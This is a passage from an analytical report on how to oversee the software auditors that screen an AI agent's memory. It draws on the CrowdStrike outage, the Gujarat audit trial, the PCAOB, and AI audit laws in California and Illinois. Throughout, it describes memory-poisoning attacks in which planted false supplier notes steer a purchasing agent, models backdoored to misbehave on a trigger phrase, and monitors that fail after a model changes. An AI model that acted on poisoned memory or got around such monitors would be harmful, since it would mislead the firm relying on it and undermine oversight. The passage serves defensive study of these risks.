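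The statement also shows that a defence that learns can require the vendor to keep customer data. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks, and admitted that this had real downsides with customers. If a hosted memory auditor had the same terms, its vendor would keep a copy of the firm's supplier notes for 30 days.

A downloaded model would have kept working through all of this, because nobody can withdraw a file that is already on the firm's disk. In exchange, according to Silicon Sands News, the firm takes on responsibility for hardware, security patches, testing and specialist staff, among other things. The file can also be dangerous, because one older format for storing models can run an attacker's program when the user loads the file. Researchers at the software company JFrog documented more than 100 malicious models of this kind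 on the Hugging Face website in early 2024. A newer format, safetensors, removes that danger by storing only data. However, somebody may still have trained the model to misbehave when it meets a particular phrase, and nobody can detect this by reading the numbers inside the model.

Compressing a model to fit cheaper hardware can also change its answers, so results published for the full-size version may not apply. The firm would need to test the compressed copy it runs.

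Governments could also interfere with local models. Silicon Sands News cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such a rule would leave existing copies working but might stop a firm from replacing them with newer models, so a local auditor it had meant to keep current could end up frozen.

### The CrowdStrike update

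An example from outside AI shows the risk of vendor updates. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' own computers and receives new detection rules over the internet. On 19 July 2024, a faulty set of rules made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch in a new type of rule, introduced in February, which defined 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first, because every early rule accepted anything in the 21st field and so the program never read it. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

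CrowdStrike's checker for this stage, a program called the Content Validator, approved the faulty rules. It compared them with the written definition, which specified 21 values, rather than with the program that would run them. A second validator built on the same definition would have approved them too. Running the new rules in the real program would have exposed the fault.

The earlier successes were also misleading. CrowdStrike had run a stress test and 12 automated test cases on the new type of rule, and had then released several rules of that type without trouble. In all of these, the 21st field accepted any value. A firm that plants the same 100 false notes after every update could be misled in the same way if those notes never test the part that is broken.

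Customers ran the Falcon security program on their own hardware, but this did not protect them. In the two-by-two table of hosting and change, Falcon belongs with the antivirus software that a firm hosts and a vendor keeps changing. The power to delay the new rules would have protected customers. CrowdStrike has since given them control over when and where such rules install, and now releases the rules to small groups first. Delay carries its own risk, as in the exposure model's example of a firm that waits a week, but waiting a few hours would have been enough here.

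CrowdStrike published dates that show how long its repairs took, but the public record on MemoryTrap doesn't show this. On the day of the failure, CrowdStrike wrote a check on the number of inputs, which it put into use eight days later. About 99% of the affected program's installations were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the code. This adds some independence, but because CrowdStrike chose the companies, they would fall short of the top score on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls the auditor.

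The CrowdStrike outage alone cannot show how often updates go wrong, because it leaves out the company's other updates. It is also an imperfect comparison for memory auditors, because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where a small error can crash the machine, and a memory auditor normally has no such access. A bad update to a memory auditor would more likely make it approve or block too much. An auditor that had begun to approve every note would be easier to overlook than millions of crashed computers, and might go unnoticed until somebody questioned the firm's purchases of boxes from Harrow.

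### Who noticed

Public cases are a biased sample. They would probably omit an update that let more false notes through without anyone noticing, as well as the many updates that worked. So counting the cases for and against updating would be a poor guide to what the firm should do.

The cases show more about where outer checkers come from. Only the makers of Agent Memory Guard found the problem by running a test they had designed to find it. Cisco's researchers chose to examine Claude Code, and CrowdStrike's customers became its testers by accident. A small firm that rents an obscure memory auditor cannot assume that anyone like Cisco will examine that auditor.

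| Case | Who hosted the check | How it changed | What failed | Who noticed | Outer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Poison Auditor | The user | The user installs new versions | It triggered a scanner, and it can send memory to an outside provider | The marketplace's scanners | The scanners, then a human reviewer |
| Agent Memory Guard | The user | The user installs new versions | Fixed patterns missed two tokens, and a size limit missed one large entry | The project, in its own tests | The project itself |
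| MemoryTrap | No auditor; Claude Code ran on the user's machine | Anthropic released a new version | The agent gave memory files too much authority | Cisco | Cisco |
| Monitor after a model change (a predicted failure) | The AI company | The agent changed and the monitor did not | The monitor's settings suited the old model | Carlucci and colleagues, from public documents | Outside researchers without access to the system |
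| Fable 5 withdrawal | Anthropic | Anthropic switched the model off, then restored it | Access to the model | Customers, as soon as it stopped | The US Commerce Department |
| CrowdStrike update | The customer, with updates under CrowdStrike's control | CrowdStrike sent new rules over the internet | The validator approved rules that crashed Windows | Customers, when their computers crashed | Customers, then two outside companies that CrowdStrike hired |

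## Evidence from human auditors, and the rules now being made for AI auditors

Governments have long had to decide who checks an auditor. Researchers tested one answer in a randomised trial at real factories, using a second set of measurements to show which auditors had told the truth.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly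 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for two years at 233 plants, chosen at random from 473. The other 240 kept the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
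- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, regardless of what the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

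Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had placed 73% of these plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

Under the new system that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors still skewed their reports. The auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

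Several audit firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. These firms had therefore been able to measure pollution all along, and the result is not explained by better pay attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour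 only where somebody acted on them, much as warnings on stored memories failed when the agent ignored them. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules raised that group's average. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### How much of this was due to rechecking

The trial cannot isolate the effect of rechecking, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, and a 20% chance of a recheck might not outweigh that. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If auditors had been randomly assigned at the old price, the fee would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

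Weaker evidence suggests that pay and rechecking each had a separate effect. When accuracy began to affect pay, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. However, the researchers did not randomise the date, so something else may have changed at the same time. Audit firms that the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too.

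Nobody rechecked the colleges, so they were the trusted root. They had less reason than the auditors to please the plants, because the rules barred them from auditing plants of this class. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Even so, one more level of imperfect checking removed most of the false reports, as the reply that tolerates some error requires. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300.

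### Inspecting financial auditors

Publicly traded American companies also choose and pay their own auditors. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, those auditors have answered to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that can investigate and fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees the board. The board must inspect audit firms with 100 or more publicly traded clients every year and publish a report on each. Only six firms have that many, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

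*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examines what happened when this oversight began. Companies came under it at different times, depending on who audited them, when their financial year ended and when the board inspected their auditor. The researchers could therefore compare companies already under oversight with those not yet covered. Once oversight began, investors responded more strongly to news about a company's earnings, and trading volume rose more when companies filed their annual reports. Gipper and colleagues conclude that oversight made the accounts more credible.

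This is good evidence that investors trusted the accounts more, but weaker evidence that the audits had improved, because the study had nothing like the colleges' readings to compare them with. An earlier version, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, acknowledges that investors see only the auditor's opinion and not most of the work behind it. It also cites a large rise in restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. The rise could mean that auditors had begun to catch errors they used to miss, or that more accounts contained errors. The paper also quotes critics who called the board's inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional".

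This chain already has three levels of checkers, and the current dispute is about whether to trust the top two. CLS Blue Sky Blog credits the inspections with substantial improvements in auditing since 2002, but asks whether the SEC or the board's new members are now trying to dilute the findings, at least for the largest and most politically influential firms. A report with few faults could reflect good audits or lenient inspectors, and a reader cannot tell which without another set of inspections.

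### Assurance levels for AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside experts with access to confidential information to audit the safety and security practices of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These experts would not inspect individual memory entries, but a firm that rents a memory auditor from such a company depends on that company's practices.

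The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company they are auditing.

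Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no current audit can exclude a company that sets out to deceive its auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB. A government would give final approval to its standards, and poor auditors could lose their accreditation. Audits would follow standard terms, so companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor. The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but its summary does not choose one. It also suggests that AI companies help fund public assessments of audit quality, which could recreate the conflict of interest one level up. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in how much auditing there is.

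The paper recommends that each audit list the assumptions its conclusions depend on, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. If an audit assumed that a memory auditor's model had not changed, weekly updates from the vendor would cancel its conclusions every week. The paper therefore proposes occasional deep audits of slow-changing matters, such as management, along with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of the rest.

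### California's registry

California enacted a law on AI auditors in September 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without joining a public registry. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. The law defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so a program that screens an assistant's notes would not have to register.

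To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and the procedure it follows. The statute does not require the state to test whether the procedure works, and the registry must carry a statement that a listing is not an endorsement. Auditors may not assess their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. Reasonable payment by the audited company does not count as such an interest. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, which would allow someone to retrace an audit later.

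The state's Government Operations Agency checks the auditors. Anyone can report misconduct to it, and the law protects an auditor's employees who do. The agency "may investigate" a report, and it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's existing rules. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, the state's accountancy board must investigate.

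This system depends on complaints. In Gujarat, plants that received falsely favourable reports had no reason to complain, and the people living downstream never saw the readings. A lenient AI auditor's clients might likewise all be satisfied, though employees or a suspicious competitor could still report the auditor.

Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in either direction between auditor and company.

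### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer writes the plan, so the auditor partly measures the company against its own promises.

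Under the Illinois audit provisions, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness, because an auditor who wanted next year's contract had a reason to be lenient this year. Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, while Illinois sets no limit. The Illinois arrangement would therefore fall short of the top score on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls the auditor.

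The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs. But to protect secrets, the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. These limits would make it hard for anyone to retrace the auditor's work. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency.

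The audit provisions do not assign anyone to inspect the auditor or repeat its tests. The lead auditor signs the report, which must disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, civil penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can enforce these penalties.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the House voted for the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The Daily Herald reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, audit content and confidentiality addressed concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, the kind of company that will have to hire these auditors. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

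| System | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who checks the auditor | What prompts a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant does both | The regulator, mostly as a formality | A report that looks false |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central pool paid | Engineering colleges | Chance, for 20% of readings |
| US company accounts | The company does both | The PCAOB, which the SEC oversees | A yearly inspection of the largest audit firms |
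| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Standard terms limit the company's choice; payment is unsettled | A new nonprofit body | Accreditation and reviews of audit quality |
| California, from 2029 | The audited company may pay | A state agency, with the accountancy board for accountants | A report of misconduct |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer does both | Nobody named in the audit provisions | Nothing specified |

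Neither Illinois nor California has adopted random rechecks, although the Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence that checking auditors' work can be effective. Each state could amend its law to have a second team repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests. Fees could cover the cost, since Illinois already charges developers and California will charge auditors.

### What carries over to software auditors

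A firm can recheck a memory auditor at random too. An employee could compare a sample of the notes the auditor approved with the firm's supplier register, as the colleges compared each report with the smoke. The employee would see at once that the firm had never approved Harrow. This works only where there is something to compare the notes with, so it would not reveal a slow drift in the assistant's aims.

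False notes are also much rarer than false pollution readings. More than 40% of readings under Gujarat's old rules were above the limit, so even a small sample exposed dishonest auditors. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 notes are false and the auditor misses one of them. Rechecking 20% of the approved notes would mean reading nearly 2,000 for a one-in-five chance of finding the mistake. Planting 100 false notes would reveal about ten mistakes with far less work. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for the same method, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the worker reports it. But planted notes test only for attacks that someone has thought of, and a random sample can include real attacks that nobody expected. The firm could do both and limit the random checks to notes that name a payee or a bank account.

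Whoever rechecks a memory auditor's work needs a different method from the auditor's, because a second copy of the auditor would probably share its blind spots. The Gujarat colleges used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors they rechecked, but this did no harm there because the auditors' main fault was dishonesty.

Having someone else pay the auditor matters most when the party that would otherwise pay prefers a lenient verdict. If the firm buys a memory auditor to protect itself, it wants the truth, because it loses money when the auditor approves Harrow. A conflict of interest arises if the company that sells the purchasing assistant also supplies the auditor, because every false note the auditor catches makes the assistant look worse. One also arises if the firm needs a clean audit to show an insurer. In either case, the insurer or an industry body could choose the auditor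 and pay for it from a common fund.

### What does not carry over

The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure smoke and began to report it honestly when they were rewarded for doing so. A reward cannot make a model recognise the Harrow note if it lacks the ability, so rechecks can measure such a model's errors but not deter them. Rewards and penalties can affect only the vendor's staff, who may then train a better model or merely one that does better on the test notes. The rechecker should therefore keep the test notes secret and replace them often.

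Reputation and liability also belong to the vendor. An audit firm that loses its certificate loses its income. A vendor could similarly lose customers, but only if they find out about its mistakes. A reputation for leniency can even attract business, as it did in Gujarat, where plants wanted lenient auditors. A customer that wants the vendor to pay for a false approval would need to put that in its contract. The Illinois penalties would not help if the vendor were too small for the Act to cover, or if its auditor had simply missed a note about cardboard boxes.

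Another difference is that a flaw in a popular memory auditor affects every customer at once, whereas a corrupt audit team in Gujarat could misreport at most 15 plants a year. But a firm can rerun a software auditor on the same hundred notes for very little money, while each audit in the trial cost about $900 and needed people on site.
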